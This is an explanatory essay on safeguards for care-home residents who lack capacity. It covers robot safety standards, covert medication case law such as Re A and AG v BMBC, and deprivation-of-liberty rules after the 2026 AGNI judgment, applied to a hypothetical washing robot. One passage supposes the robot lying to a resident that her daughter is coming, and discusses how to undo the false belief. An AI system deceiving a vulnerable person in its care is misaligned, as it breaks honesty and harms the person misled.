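ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014), is a safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, including their physical contact with people, but it does not apply to robots that are medical devices. ISO also warned that there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised data at the time on pain or injury limits for impacts. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard without finding an agreed limit on how hard a robot may bump into an 84-year-old.

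A second edition of the standard, covering service robots in general, will replace the 2014 edition. According to ISO, the final draft was still in the approval phase in June 2026, and the 2014 edition remained current. The contents list ISO published for an earlier draft is close to what a robot's checkers would want to know, with clauses on physical contact, mental stress, stopping, speed control, force control and the robot's autonomous decisions.

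That draft, ISO (2024), also shows the limits of the approach. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. This is a reasonable engineering term for contact that the design anticipates, but it doesn't depend on whether Margaret permits the contact. The draft places its safety requirements on the manufacturer and the supplier, so no clause in its contents list gives anyone the job of checking the robot for a particular resident. Such a standard is like a medicine's licence, and a home would still need the equivalent of a pharmacist to make that check.

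The draft makes some allowance for possible differences between old people and the people engineers have measured. A footnote requires manufacturers to consider whether the figures in two of the cited standards, on how fast people approach machines and on ergonomic design, suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The footnote does not extend this requirement to limits on contact force.

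The assessor who checks a robot that lifts Margaret may have no robot standard to rely on, unless other rules apply, perhaps because the robot is a medical device. The 2024 draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting people with service robots, though the final text could still change this. The industrial standard, ISO 10218-2, also excludes lifting or transporting people.

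ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) now includes most of an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. One annex gives limits for brief impacts and for sustained contact, such as when a robot traps someone's hand. The annex is informative, which in a standard means it is guidance, not a requirement.

ISO intended these limits for factories, though they are tempting to use elsewhere because they are numbers. The standard's introduction describes workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the operators are "working adults". Its scope (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, and service robots to which the public has access. A supplier who says that a washing robot stays within the ISO 10218 limits may be right, but those limits were not written for someone like Margaret.

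A further ISO standard, covering requirements common to industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in April 2026. According to its scope, people of "any age or ability" can use service robots. That is the right population, but the standard will need data about them.

### Whom the contact limits describe

DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body for workers, funded a study of pain thresholds in 100 people. In DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on each person's body, steadily increasing the force until it hurt. Standards writers then adopted pressure values from the results, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

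The volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 66, and 40 of them were metal workers. The median pain threshold at the chewing muscle was 15 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a kilogram and a half. The most sensitive tenth felt pain there at 9 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. The median at the pad of the index finger was 58 newtons. Most of the variation came from differences between individuals, which is a reason for a nurse to set Margaret's limit herself instead of taking it from a table.

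The researchers recorded 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, about one in 750, but ten of the 100 volunteers had at least one. A robot that washes the same person every day would soon touch them more times than the 120 or so measurements each volunteer had on average.

DGUV concluded that these thresholds were safe limits for clamping and pressing on healthy people, and that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Age made little difference in the study, as a supplier might point out, but only up to 66. The study also measured pain, which may not be the main danger for Margaret, because fragile skin can tear or bruise under a force that doesn't hurt much at the time.

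The method also differs from washing someone who resists. The researchers fixed each body part rigidly in a frame, as DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes, and the volunteers pressed a button when it hurt. Margaret moves, and may not be able to say that something hurts. When she pulls against a grip, she adds her own force to the machine's. The probe pressed into the skin, whereas a washing pad rubs across it, and rubbing can damage fragile skin even at low pressure.

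A limit based on pain also assumes that the person did not choose the contact and wants it to end. In a factory, a robot trapping someone's hand would be an accident, but a robot that keeps washing Margaret while she resists would be working as its operator intended, even if staying below her pain threshold made the washing less harmful.

### Use outside the maker's stated purpose

In the UK, whether a robot counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer states. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, qualifying purposes include preventing, treating or alleviating disease, and compensating for an injury or disability. A robot sold to protect the skin of bedridden patients could well qualify. One sold as a convenient way to bathe might not, even if the two machines were identical. A manufacturer of a medical device must produce clinical evidence for its stated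 purpose and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

Suppose that, according to its manual, Margaret's washing robot is meant for adults who can follow instructions and ask it to stop. Using it while she pushes it away would be outside that purpose, much as crushing a tablet can be outside its licence. Staff must tell a prescriber about the tablet, but there may be no prescriber to tell about the robot, and the home may take on responsibility that the manufacturer would otherwise have carried. The home should therefore tell the named nurse and the manufacturer in writing, and ask the manufacturer whether it has any evidence about people who resist.

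The manufacturer probably has no data on using force against someone who resists, since published trials of washing robots have used mannequins and healthy volunteers. A pharmacist who found no information about crushing a drug would normally advise against it. By the same standard, the people checking the robot should refuse to let it use force against Margaret's resistance, though they might approve a robot that keeps to the limits in her washing record.

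Holding robots to this standard may seem unfair, since nobody measures how hard a human carer grips. A carer who feels Margaret's skin start to slide can ease off without knowing the force in newtons. But some carers grip too hard, and a robot would at least keep to whatever limit the nurse set, which is a good reason to collect the missing data. Researchers could not ethically force care on people with dementia to find out how much they can bear, but they could measure the forces that experienced carers use in ordinary washing. They could also ask volunteers in their eighties, who can consent and stop the test, to pull away from the robot.

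## Review, and how a covert plan ends

The people who approve hiding Margaret's medicine base their decision on how she is that week. Six months later she may be taking tablets openly again, dislike the yoghurt used to hide the drug, or no longer need it. Under English guidance, every covert plan is therefore temporary, and someone should keep checking whether to continue it.

### What a review has to settle

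The guidance comes down to four rules:

1. Staff hide a medicine for the shortest possible time.
2. They set review dates to suit the person.
3. A new medicine or a changed dose needs a new decision.
4. They reassess the person's capacity as well as the medicine.

The shortest possible time is easy to work out for antibiotics, because the course ends after a week or so. It is harder to work out for levothyroxine, which Margaret will need for life. For her, the rule can only mean hiding the tablet until she will take it openly, or until hiding it does more harm than the drug does good.

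Review dates should depend on what might change. A person confused by an infection needs another review within days, while a sensible time to first review hidden levothyroxine is when the blood test comes back, a month or two later. If a home reviews everyone every six months, a woman who recovers from an infection in a week could be given hidden tablets for months after she is well enough to discuss them.

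A stronger dose may make Margaret drowsy or unsteady, and it may come as a tablet that the pharmacist has not checked. Kitzinger (2023) points out in *Unplanned disclosure and (still) no agreed 'exit plan'* that someone who does not know she is taking a medicine cannot monitor its side effects. Margaret can't tell her GP that any dizziness began when the tablet changed, so staff have to make the connection for her.

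People can follow all four rules without asking how the plan will end. The clearest example is the case of A, the young woman whose carers hid a hormone tablet in her food.

### How A's treatment began

A was born in 1998 and grew up with her mother, who taught her at home. She has a mild learning disability, autism and epilepsy. She does not have dementia, and she could expect to live for decades with whatever she learned about her treatment. Her ovaries do not produce the hormones that bring on puberty, and she had not gone through it by 18. Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) would start puberty and protect her bones and heart, but she refused to take it.

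The local authority went to the Court of Protection in 2018. Judge Moir found that A lacked capacity, and that her mother had failed to encourage the treatment or had dissuaded her from it. In April 2019 the judge ordered A's move to a care home, hoping that she would accept treatment once away from her mother. A still refused, even after the court suspended all contact between them in June 2020.

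That September Moir (2020), in *A Local Authority v A & Ors*, authorised staff to crush the tablets into A's food. She had found that the treatment should have begun five years earlier, and she accepted that further delay made it less effective. The barrister for the Official Solicitor, who represented A's interests in court, listed the advantages and disadvantages. The advantages included puberty and a normal life expectancy. The disadvantages included A's refusal and the risk that she would find out and stop trusting her carers. The hospital's barrister suggested that A could prepare her own meals if she then refused to eat.

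Moir did not tell A's mother about the hearing, because she believed the mother would warn A. The local authority, the hospital trust and the Official Solicitor all supported the application, so nobody at the hearing opposed it. The judgment approves a plan for giving the tablets but contains no end date, no review date and no arrangements for telling A.

### Two years of reviews

The daily offers and hidden doses began in December 2020. The court reviewed the order in May 2021 and March 2022, again without the knowledge of A's mother, according to Kitzinger (2023). A judge therefore reviewed A's plan regularly, but only people who had supported it from the start took part. In April 2022 A's mother asked the court to let A come home and offered to persuade her to take the medicine, not knowing that A was already being given it every day. The case later led the Court of Protection to issue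 guidance on closed hearings.

By then the treatment had worked. A had gone through puberty, which can't be reversed, and in June 2022 her medicine changed to maintenance therapy, which staff hid in the same way. This clearly called for a new decision, because the purpose of the treatment had changed from bringing about puberty to protecting A for as long as she took the medicine, which her doctor recommended for life. According to Lord Justice Peter Jackson's (2024) chronology in *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)*, a judge next reviewed the treatment in September.

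That judge, Mr Justice Poole, had taken over the case. He found that the benefits of the hidden tablets had fallen since A went through puberty, while the risk of discovery had grown because her body had visibly changed. He thought that covert treatment was unsustainable in the long term but that stopping it at once would not be in her best interests. He told her mother what had happened and forbade her to tell A. He also ordered the local authority and the hospital trust to write a plan for moving to open medication. The plan had to cover what staff would tell A about her puberty, the continuing treatment and the hidden doses.

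### The plan nobody wrote

Jackson records that they never drew up this plan, though they did file a document. *No 'exit plan'* (Kitzinger, 2022) quotes the mother's account of the first version, which proposed six more months of hidden tablets unless a new nurse could persuade A to take them openly. Poole worried that staff had no answer ready if A asked why her body had changed, and urged them to prepare one as soon as possible.

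The local authority later explained that the professionals did not think ending covert treatment was in A's best interests. But people who want a treatment to continue can write down what they will do if it has to stop.

At a health education session on 3 March 2023, staff told A that a woman with her condition would not grow breasts. She replied that she had them. Staff let her think that puberty had come naturally but late, and she reasonably concluded that she did not have the condition. A week later she asked her mother why, in that case, she couldn't come home.

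The deception had now damaged the evidence everyone was relying on. Staff were hiding from A the best proof that she needed hormones, which was that they had brought on puberty. She had refused them for years before the deception, and the court continued to find that she lacked capacity. But an assessor would now have found it harder to tell how much of her reasoning came from her disability and how much from what staff had told her.

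The expert evidence on her capacity was also old. The independent expert had reported in September 2018 that puberty might help her to gain capacity. Poole decided that she needed a new expert assessment in March 2023, more than two years after the treatment began. If a treatment may restore someone's ability to decide about it, the first review should set a date for reassessing that ability.

### Ending the treatment

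At the final hearing in January 2024, the professionals wanted covert treatment to continue. A's endocrinologist said that without HRT she might have menopausal symptoms in her twenties, would probably lose 20% of her bone density, and would have at least an 88% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Poole asked what the absolute risk was, and the doctor couldn't say. An 88% increase would turn a risk of 2 in 100 into nearly 4 in 100, or a risk of 20 in 100 into nearly 38 in 100, and the second would be a much stronger reason for deceiving someone. Poole still accepted that the increase was very significant.

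Poole also had to consider the restrictions that made the covert medication possible. Staff could give A the hidden tablets only while she lived in a care home against her will, away from her mother, with limits on their contact. The hospital's barrister later accepted that the treatment was the central justification for removing her from home. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v A, B and the Hospital Trust* (2024), Poole doubted that a balance sheet helped much in comparing things as different as medical risk, autonomy and relationships. He focused on whether the remaining benefit still justified all the restrictions.

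In March 2024 Poole decided that covert treatment should stop, that staff should tell A about it, and that she should go home whether or not she agreed to take HRT. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in May. Jackson thought Poole should have warned the parties that he was considering an outcome none of them had proposed, but did not find the process unfair. Jackson also warned that years of rolling reviews should not be treated as normal, because the Court of Protection is not a person's guardian. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Where every option is problematic* treats this as the judgment's main lesson.

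### The argument about telling her

The professionals had serious reasons not to tell A. Her endocrinologist compared telling her to stepping on a landmine on purpose when there might be a way through the minefield. She had not reacted to the changes in her body, she met few people who could reveal the secret, and the team had a contingency plan. Telling her might also destroy her remaining trust in doctors, whom she would need for her epilepsy. The local authority's barrister added that if A's mother helped to tell her, A would see her mother as the honest one, without understanding that her mother's influence had led to the deception.

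Poole thought there was no safe route through the minefield, because a single mistake by one person on one day would be enough. This argument is strong because the treatment would last so long. Suppose the chance of a slip on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one slip is then under 4% over a year, but about two in three over thirty years. A team planning for the next few months could reasonably stay silent, but a judge considering the rest of A's life could hardly count on the silence lasting.

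He also thought that honesty gave A the best chance of accepting the medicine, since staff could then tell her what it had already done for her. The March 2023 session supports this view, because the false account had given her a new reason to refuse. She may have had little trust in professionals left to lose, since in January 2024 she told her solicitor that she would never believe or trust any of them. Jackson found the argument for controlled disclosure powerful, though he held only that Poole was entitled to accept it.

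### What happened when she knew

Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the hearing in June 2024, describes a plan for telling A over a few days:

1. On the first day, someone tells her that she is going home.
2. On the next, after she has had that day's medicine, staff tell her about the court's decisions and the hidden tablets. They hide no more doses from then on.
3. On the third day, they answer her questions.
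4. On the fourth, she goes home.

Poole offered to write her a letter explaining that the court, not her mother or her doctors, had made the decisions. He wanted her to be able to trust that the hidden doses had stopped.

Martin worried that offering A a tablet every day had itself done harm. By November 2022 she had refused more than 700 times, believing that staff respected her answer, and she would now learn that none of those refusals had counted. Without any offers, nobody would have known if she had changed her mind. But for a tablet that someone may need for life, a weekly offer might reveal a change of mind nearly as soon and involve far fewer false choices.

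A went home on 5 July. At a hearing in October, which Martin (2024) also observed, the judge reported evidence from A's mother that A was taking HRT every day by choice. A had also taken it during eight days in hospital in September. Her blood test there did not show the expected hormone levels, but because she had been unwell, the hospital doctor advised against treating the result as evidence that she had stopped taking it.

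The professionals had expected her to go on refusing, and Poole had thought it unlikely that she would agree. The result does not prove that telling her the truth changed her mind, because she also went home and regained her mother's support within days. She would not see the hospital consultant and turned down support from a care agency, but she let social workers and the learning disability team visit. The disaster her doctor had feared did not happen in the first three months.

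### Writing the ending first

Poole drew a general lesson from the case. Before covert medication begins, he wrote, people should ask "how and when it will end" and plan for it. On appeal, the professionals argued that no guidance from NICE or CQC required this, and the Court of Appeal declined to issue any guidance of its own. It therefore remains one judge's advice from a very unusual case, but a care home could follow it by adding half a page to the management plan. Margaret's might cover these possibilities:

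- **She starts taking the tablet openly.** Staff stop hiding it and record how long this lasts.
- **The GP stops the medicine.** The plan ends that day, and a new drug does not inherit it.
- **She regains capacity.** She decides about the medicine herself, and a named person tells her about the hidden doses.
- **She finds out.** Staff give her an honest answer agreed in advance, and food or drink that she can see is unopened. A had once insisted on bottled water because she suspected that someone might tamper with her drinks.
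- **She moves to another home.** The new home makes its own decision instead of copying the old one.

Telling Margaret may differ from telling A, who understood what staff said about puberty and drew conclusions from it. If Margaret forgets within minutes, telling her could frighten her at every breakfast and leave her no better informed. But if she was confused because of an infection and has recovered, she can understand what happened and may face the same decision again, so she should hear what staff gave her, why, who decided and that it has stopped. In the many cases between these, staff could ask whether knowing would help her make any choice. If she asked directly, that would be a strong reason to tell her.

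### Expiry dates for a robot

A covert plan that passes its review date tends to continue, because nothing physically prevents a carer from crushing the next tablet. A robot could have a stricter limit, with software that stores the date when permission to continue despite Margaret's resistance expires and disables that permission afterwards.

After the permission lapsed, the robot could still wash her when she was willing, and carers could still clean her by hand under sections 5 and 6 of the Mental Capacity Act. So she would not have to lie in a wet bed if the date passed on a Saturday night. The greater danger is that a manager renews every permission with one click. The software should accept a new date only with a new record, signed by someone who has recently watched her being washed.

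Some permissions should end before their end date. Margaret's washing record allows the robot to clean around broken skin, so that permission should end when the nurse finds that the skin has healed. In A's case, the court order continued after the treatment had achieved its main purpose. If a record states what the override is for, a carer can see when that purpose no longer applies.

### Which changes reopen the decision

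Giving the robot a new task requires a new best-interests decision, just as adding a new medicine does. Other changes, including some that bedside staff might not notice, should also suspend the override until someone has checked them.

| What changes | Closest equivalent for a medicine | Before the robot may override Margaret again |
|---|---|---|
| Software that affects movement, sensing or force | A new strength or formulation | An engineer repeats the tests of stopping and pulling away, and the nurse checks the limits |
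| A new gripper or washing pad | A tablet in a different form | The engineer and nurse check the pressure wherever it touches her |
| Her body, such as a broken wrist or a new blood thinner that makes her bruise easily | A new illness or a drug that interacts | The nurse reviews the record the same day |
| Her understanding, or her willingness to accept care | Recovered capacity, or taking the tablet openly | A new capacity assessment, and a wash without any override |
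| The carer beside her | A different person giving the dose | The new carer learns her stopping signs and the stop button |

Software is the hardest of these to manage. Suppliers may send updates every few weeks, and a home that had to hold a meeting for each one might start refusing security fixes. Most updates won't affect how the robot touches anyone, but the home can't rely on the supplier's description to know which do. An update that "improves tracking of arm movement" sounds harmless, but it could make it harder for a resident to pull her arm out of a sleeve.

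A workable rule would be to switch off the override after every update until someone independent of the supplier had run the same short set of tests on a mannequin. If the results matched those on record, the nurse could restore the permission without a meeting. A robot that learns from each wash would need another rule, because its behaviour could change without an update. The home could turn off the learning while the override is in force.

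Reviewers also need to be careful with the robot's records. Suppose Margaret pushed the machine away in 12 of her first 14 washes but only 3 of the last 14. She may have got used to it, or the wound may have stopped hurting, but she may also be drowsy from a new drug or have given up. The log is the same in each case. A carer who knows her may notice whether she holds out her hand or lies facing the wall, and should write that down too.

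### When she already knows

When a robot washes Margaret against her resistance, staff have no secret to reveal afterwards, because she was there. But if they simply let the robot's permission to override her lapse, nothing has changed from her point of view, because the robot that carried on when she pushed it is still in her room.

Someone should tell Margaret that it won't happen again, and the home must keep that promise. A could not see that her food no longer contained a tablet, and Martin wondered whether she would believe it. Margaret can see whether the robot has gone. If the home keeps it for washes she accepts, the robot should stop at her first push and not restart.

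Margaret may forget the explanation and still be afraid of the robot. A carer she likes may then have to wash her by hand for weeks before she relaxes, and staff would need to allow time for that when they agree to use the robot. They should also tell her who was responsible. Poole wanted A to know that a court had made the decisions, so that she would not blame the wrong people. A carer can tell Margaret, "We decided to do that, and we've stopped." If the robot apologised in its own voice, it would obscure that people had made the decision.

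Martin's worry about false choices also applies to what the robot says before a wash. If it asks "May I wash you now?" and washes Margaret even though she says no, she learns that her answer doesn't matter. The robot should ask only when a refusal will stop it. Otherwise the carer should tell her plainly what is about to happen and why.

If a robot has lied to Margaret, the situation is more like A's, because she still holds a false belief. If it told her that her daughter was coming, removing that line from its software does not help Margaret, who is still waiting. Someone has to correct the belief that day and tell the daughter what the robot said. Otherwise the daughter may arrive on Sunday to find her mother asking why she didn't come on Thursday.

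## Scrutiny from outside the care home

Most of the people who review Margaret's plan also helped to make it. Even if they are all conscientious, they may share a mistake. In A's case, the first judges to review the treatment heard only from people who supported it. In England and Wales, the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS) have been the usual way for an outsider to examine what happens to a resident, but since June 2026 they have applied to fewer people.

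### How DoLS works

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects physical liberty. A state may detain someone only under a procedure laid down by law, and the detained person is entitled to a quick court decision on whether the detention is lawful. A resident who lacks capacity and lives behind a locked door may be detained in this sense, however kind the staff are. DoLS provides the procedure for care homes and hospitals:

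1. The home asks the local authority, usually the council, to authorise the confinement.
2. The council sends assessors. One of them, the best interests assessor, considers whether the resident is deprived of her liberty and whether this is necessary, proportionate and in her best interests.
3. If the assessors support it, the council authorises the confinement for up to 12 months and can attach conditions that the home must meet.
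4. The council appoints a relevant person's representative, often a relative, to support the resident and speak for her.
5. The resident or her representative can ask the council for a review, which it must carry out, or challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection.

A DoLS authorisation covers only confinement, so anyone who medicates or washes the resident still needs the protection of sections 5 and 6 of the Mental Capacity Act. DoLS matters for covert medication because the assessor and the representative may notice the hidden tablets and ask about them.

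### Sedatives that the council did not know about

In AG v BMBC, the case of the 92-year-old woman whose care home hid sedatives in her food or drink, people outside the home did not ask enough questions. CASCAIDr, an organisation that advises on social care law, summarises the case in *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH*. AG had Alzheimer's disease and was living in squalor when she fell and was taken to hospital in 2014. Professionals placed her in a care home, and the council authorised her confinement for 12 months. She usually refused her medicines, so staff hid them. The medicines included thyroxin, the hormone that Margaret takes, and promethazine, which is sedating.

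In February 2015 AG's GP prescribed diazepam, a stronger sedative, and staff hid that too. The home does not appear to have told the council or AG's representative about the change. The hidden medicines came to light only because of a separate court case about whether AG could make visits outside the home or return to her own.

The home's manager discussed the covert medication with the social worker and the best interests assessor in November 2014. The assessor did not think the medication was relevant to the authorisation, recommended no conditions and proposed that the authorisation last the maximum 12 months without a review.

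Everyone in the case accepted that the original decision to hide AG's medicine was necessary and proportionate, and the sedatives did not appear to have harmed her. District Judge Bellamy still thought that the home had hidden them without proper safeguards. In 2016 he gave guidance for future cases, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy quotes. Put into the order in which people would follow it, it requires these steps:

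1. The home fully consults health professionals and the family. If they can't agree, someone applies to the court immediately.
2. The assessor and the council name the covert treatment in the assessment and the authorisation.
3. The council uses conditions to require reviews. If the authorisation lasts longer than six months, reviews of the care plan should be regular, possibly monthly.
4. The family and health professionals take part in reviews, above all when the authorisation lasts the full 12 months.
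5. The representative takes a full part as well, so that she can ask the council for a formal review.
6. A change to the hidden medicine or the treatment regime triggers a review.

According to CASCAIDr, the judge thought the council would not necessarily have to review the authorisation after a straightforward substitution, but should review it after a change that sedates someone or affects her behaviour. Swapping one of Margaret's tablets for an equivalent might therefore need only the home's own review, but the move from promethazine to diazepam should have gone to the council.

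The judge also said that if an assessor learns that the home failed to mention an additional restriction or interference with the resident's autonomy, the council should review the authorisation at once. His decision does not bind other courts, but the weakness he identified extends well beyond AG's case, because a council may depend almost entirely on the home to find out that anything has changed.

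### What the Supreme Court changed

In 2014 the Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" in Cheshire West. Someone was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. If she also lacked capacity to agree to the arrangements, she was deprived of her liberty.

On 2 June 2026 seven justices unanimously overruled that decision. The case, which lawyers call AGNI, began when Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change an official code so that adults who lack capacity could consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. The UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), lists six errors in Cheshire West, each of which affects the answer for someone like Margaret.

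| Question | Cheshire West | Since 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether she is confined? | The acid test | Her whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions |
| Does it matter if she doesn't object? | No | Yes, if she is able to object |
| Does an ordinary, homely setting matter? | No | Yes, it points away from confinement |
| What if her own illness keeps her there? | It makes no difference | There must be some restriction imposed from outside |
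| Does the purpose matter? | No | Yes, though it doesn't settle the question |
| Can she consent without legal capacity? | No | Yes, if she is aware enough of her arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them |

The two parts of the acid test are still relevant, but they are no longer enough to decide whether a person is deprived of her liberty. In borderline cases, her situation is compared with being held in a prison cell. If there is serious doubt about how the person feels, nobody should infer that she consents.

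Suppose Margaret's home has a keypad on the front door and staff are always nearby. Under the acid test she was deprived of her liberty even if she liked her room and had never tried the door, so an assessor visited her and she had a representative. Today, if she seems settled, the home may reasonably conclude that she is not deprived of her liberty. It then has no reason to apply to the council, and she gets no assessor's visit and no representative.

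There is a good argument for this result, since the old test treated a contented woman with round-the-clock carers as a detainee, and assessing her is itself intrusive. But DoLS had also become a way to get an outsider to look at sedation, restraint and hidden medicines, and the judgment provided no substitute.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources*, written by one of the Attorney General's barristers, says the justices relied on safeguards elsewhere in the law, including the Mental Capacity Act, and gave more weight to Article 8 than the 2014 majority had. Those safeguards still apply to Margaret, but they do not automatically trigger a visit to her. *The Discipline of Reasons* (Wells, 2026) objects on constitutional grounds to removing people from protection because they appear content, and invokes Magna Carta's guarantee against detention without law. 39 Essex Chambers explains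 that the judgment cannot be appealed to the European Court of Human Rights because it did not decide any individual's rights.

### When a refusal counts as an objection

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) published guidance on 15 June 2026. In DHSC's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), any objection points towards a deprivation of liberty, and the signs of objection could include:

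- trying to leave
- refusing care or physically rejecting it, for example by pushing staff away
- physical restraint, or one-to-one care to manage behaviour
- covert medication, if the person objects to the medication
- sedating medication to manage behaviour, if it affects the person's ability to object.

The fourth sign covers objections that an assessor might not see. Margaret eats her yoghurt without complaint because she doesn't know it contains a tablet she refused, and an assessor who watched her at breakfast might think she was content. Under the guidance, the fact that staff are hiding the tablet counts as evidence that she objects.

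These signs do not settle the matter, because the legal question is whether she objects to her confinement, and a woman can hate being washed but be very fond of the home. The Supreme Court thought that one of the people in the Cheshire West case, known as MEG, was not deprived of her liberty, because she was happy where she lived. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases since June, notes that the court reached this view despite her occasional outbursts and tranquillising medication.

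Lower courts have since accepted considerable physical intervention. Weightmans describes Mustafa, a 15-year-old whose residential school restrained him every nine or ten days on average. His guardian wanted independent oversight of the restraint, but the judge found that Mustafa was generally happy and not deprived of his liberty. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* describes a 16-year-old who lived behind locked doors. At least three staff always watched him, and they had restrained him three times in three months. The judge called the case finely balanced but found no deprivation of liberty.

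A strong objection can lead a court to find a deprivation of liberty. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (2026) describes a case in which the judge relied heavily on the person's objection in finding one. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) discusses a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean. The judge said that restraint lasting more than a moment was not by itself a deprivation. Brief sedation to keep her calm on the way to theatre did not amount to one, but it might well have done if doctors had sedated her because she strongly objected to the operation.

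### Who still has an outside check

From the guidance and the cases so far, residents like Margaret would probably fall into these groups:

- **She keeps trying to leave or asking to go home.** She is the most likely to be covered.
- **She has stopped objecting since staff began hiding a sedative in her tea.** The home should refer her to the council. The Supreme Court regarded medicating someone into near-unconsciousness to keep them compliant as clearly relevant.
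- **She is settled, but staff hide a thyroid tablet that she refuses.** This points towards a deprivation of liberty, but may not be enough on its own.
- **She is settled, but fights whoever washes her.** The result may depend on how often it happens and how much force staff use. Weightmans asks whether Mustafa's case would have gone differently if staff had restrained him every day, and washing is a daily task.
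- **She can't get out of bed and can't form a wish to leave.** DHSC thinks a deprivation of liberty unlikely, because her condition is what keeps her there.

DHSC tells providers to refer a resident if they are unsure whether she objects, or if she is sometimes content and sometimes objects. Margaret pushes carers away at night and smiles at them over lunch, so a home that follows the guidance would refer her before letting a robot override her.

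The bedridden group matters most for robots. Chinese care institutions already use a machine to clean bedridden residents, who are an obvious market for washing robots elsewhere. A woman who can't leave her bed may still push a washing pad away, but she is among the least likely on this list to have a representative who would hear about it.

### Later guidance and the promised replacement

DHSC updated its June guidance on 22 September, according to a listing on Mental Capacity Law and Policy, and had promised further guidance with practical case studies. The Care Minister, Alison McGovern, replied in September to questions from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* reports that she said more guidance would come in the autumn and warned practitioners against "superficial or rushed assessments", but announced no change to the legislation. The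 official DoLS statistics DHSC published in November cover 2025 to 2026, which is too early to show how many people have lost an authorisation.

Parliament passed a replacement for DoLS, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019, but no government has brought it into force. The government said in October 2025 that it would consult on the scheme, and Local Government Lawyer's *Consultation on Liberty Protection Safeguards to be launched by Government next year* (2025) gave the first half of 2026 as the date. The consultation does not appear to have opened. The scheme would help with robots in one respect, because a specially approved professional would have to look at the case if there was reason to believe that the person did not want to live in the place or did not want the care provided there. But it would still apply only to people deprived of their liberty, and the Supreme Court has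 just made that group smaller.

### When a case should go to court

A court is the most independent check and the slowest, but covert medication does not always need a court's approval. Under guidance that the Court of Protection issued in January 2020, doctors may treat a person who lacks capacity without applying to the court if they have followed the Mental Capacity Act and professional guidance and everyone agrees. If someone with an interest in the person's welfare disagrees, it is "highly probable" that an application is appropriate. The guidance also favours an application where the treatment seriously interferes with the person's Convention rights.

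Read literally, this last part would require a judge to review nearly every covert plan, because courts regard all covert medication as a serious interference with Article 8. Homes do not work that way, and Bellamy's guidance calls for an application only where agreement fails. The case of XB, the detained man whose hospital hid blood-pressure medicine from him, helps to show when an application is needed. In *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors*, Theis (2020) approved the plan but criticised the hospital trust for applying so late.

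XB's brother and sister accepted that he needed the medicine. From October 2019 they asked for a court to decide, so that he would be represented and they could support him without having taken part in the deception. The trust had not invited them to the meeting that first approved the hidden doses. On 30 November XB discovered the medicine in his coffee. The following March he agreed to take it openly, but he withdrew his agreement 12 days later.

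The trust's lawyers first advised that it did not need to apply urgently, because nobody seemed to dispute that the treatment was in XB's best interests. They changed their advice a day after receiving meeting minutes that recorded the family's request. The trust restarted the hidden doses in April 2020, applied in August and reached a hearing in December. Theis held that the covert treatment, the family's wish for a court decision, and the risk to XB's relationships with his doctors and relatives had together made an application necessary. She also thought the trust should have applied first and gathered expert evidence afterwards.

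If Margaret's daughter agrees to the hidden levothyroxine and is content for the GP to decide, the decision doesn't need to go to a judge. If she says, "I know Mum needs it, but I don't want it to be our decision," XB's case is a good reason to take that request seriously. Since the Court of Appeal's 2026 ruling in Townsend v Epsom and St Helier, a doctor can't avoid a best-interests analysis by calling the decision purely clinical. The Court of Protection can therefore decide a dispute over the treatment as a question of best interests.

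Washing is not medical treatment, so the 2020 guidance does not strictly cover it, but the reasoning behind the guidance still applies. In the earlier washing record, Margaret's daughter objects to the robot working at night. If talking to her does not resolve this, the home should go to court, and carers should replace the robot at night until a judge decides. The home should also go to court if it wants the robot to hold or block Margaret, even if her family agrees. Daily force by a machine is at least as serious an interference as hiding a tablet in a cup of coffee, and the home has no earlier judgment to rely on.

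### The robot's log as evidence

Bellamy was concerned that councils know only what care homes tell them. A washing robot could reduce that dependence, because its sensors can record each time Margaret pushes it away, how hard she pushes and what it does next. Records like this may be the best evidence available of what some people want. The judge in the caesarean case observed that the young woman usually showed her preferences by reacting to events rather than discussing them in advance, and the same is true of many people with advanced dementia.

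But someone has to decide what the robot records. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that Margaret pushes the pad 30 times over two weeks and the software records only the six pushes above 20 newtons. If an update raises the threshold to 30 newtons, the log for the next two weeks may show one push, even though she resisted just as much. A reviewer would think she was getting used to the machine. Anyone outside the home who relies on the log needs to know the threshold and when it last changed.

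The home should not be able to edit the robot's log. Weightmans reports that the judge in Re AR, a case about a 25-year-old man in supported living, recalled how staff in Cheshire West had altered records to play down concerns. The incentive to do this has grown, because a resident's objection now helps to decide whether an outsider visits. The supplier could send a copy of each entry to the council or the resident's representative as the robot records it.

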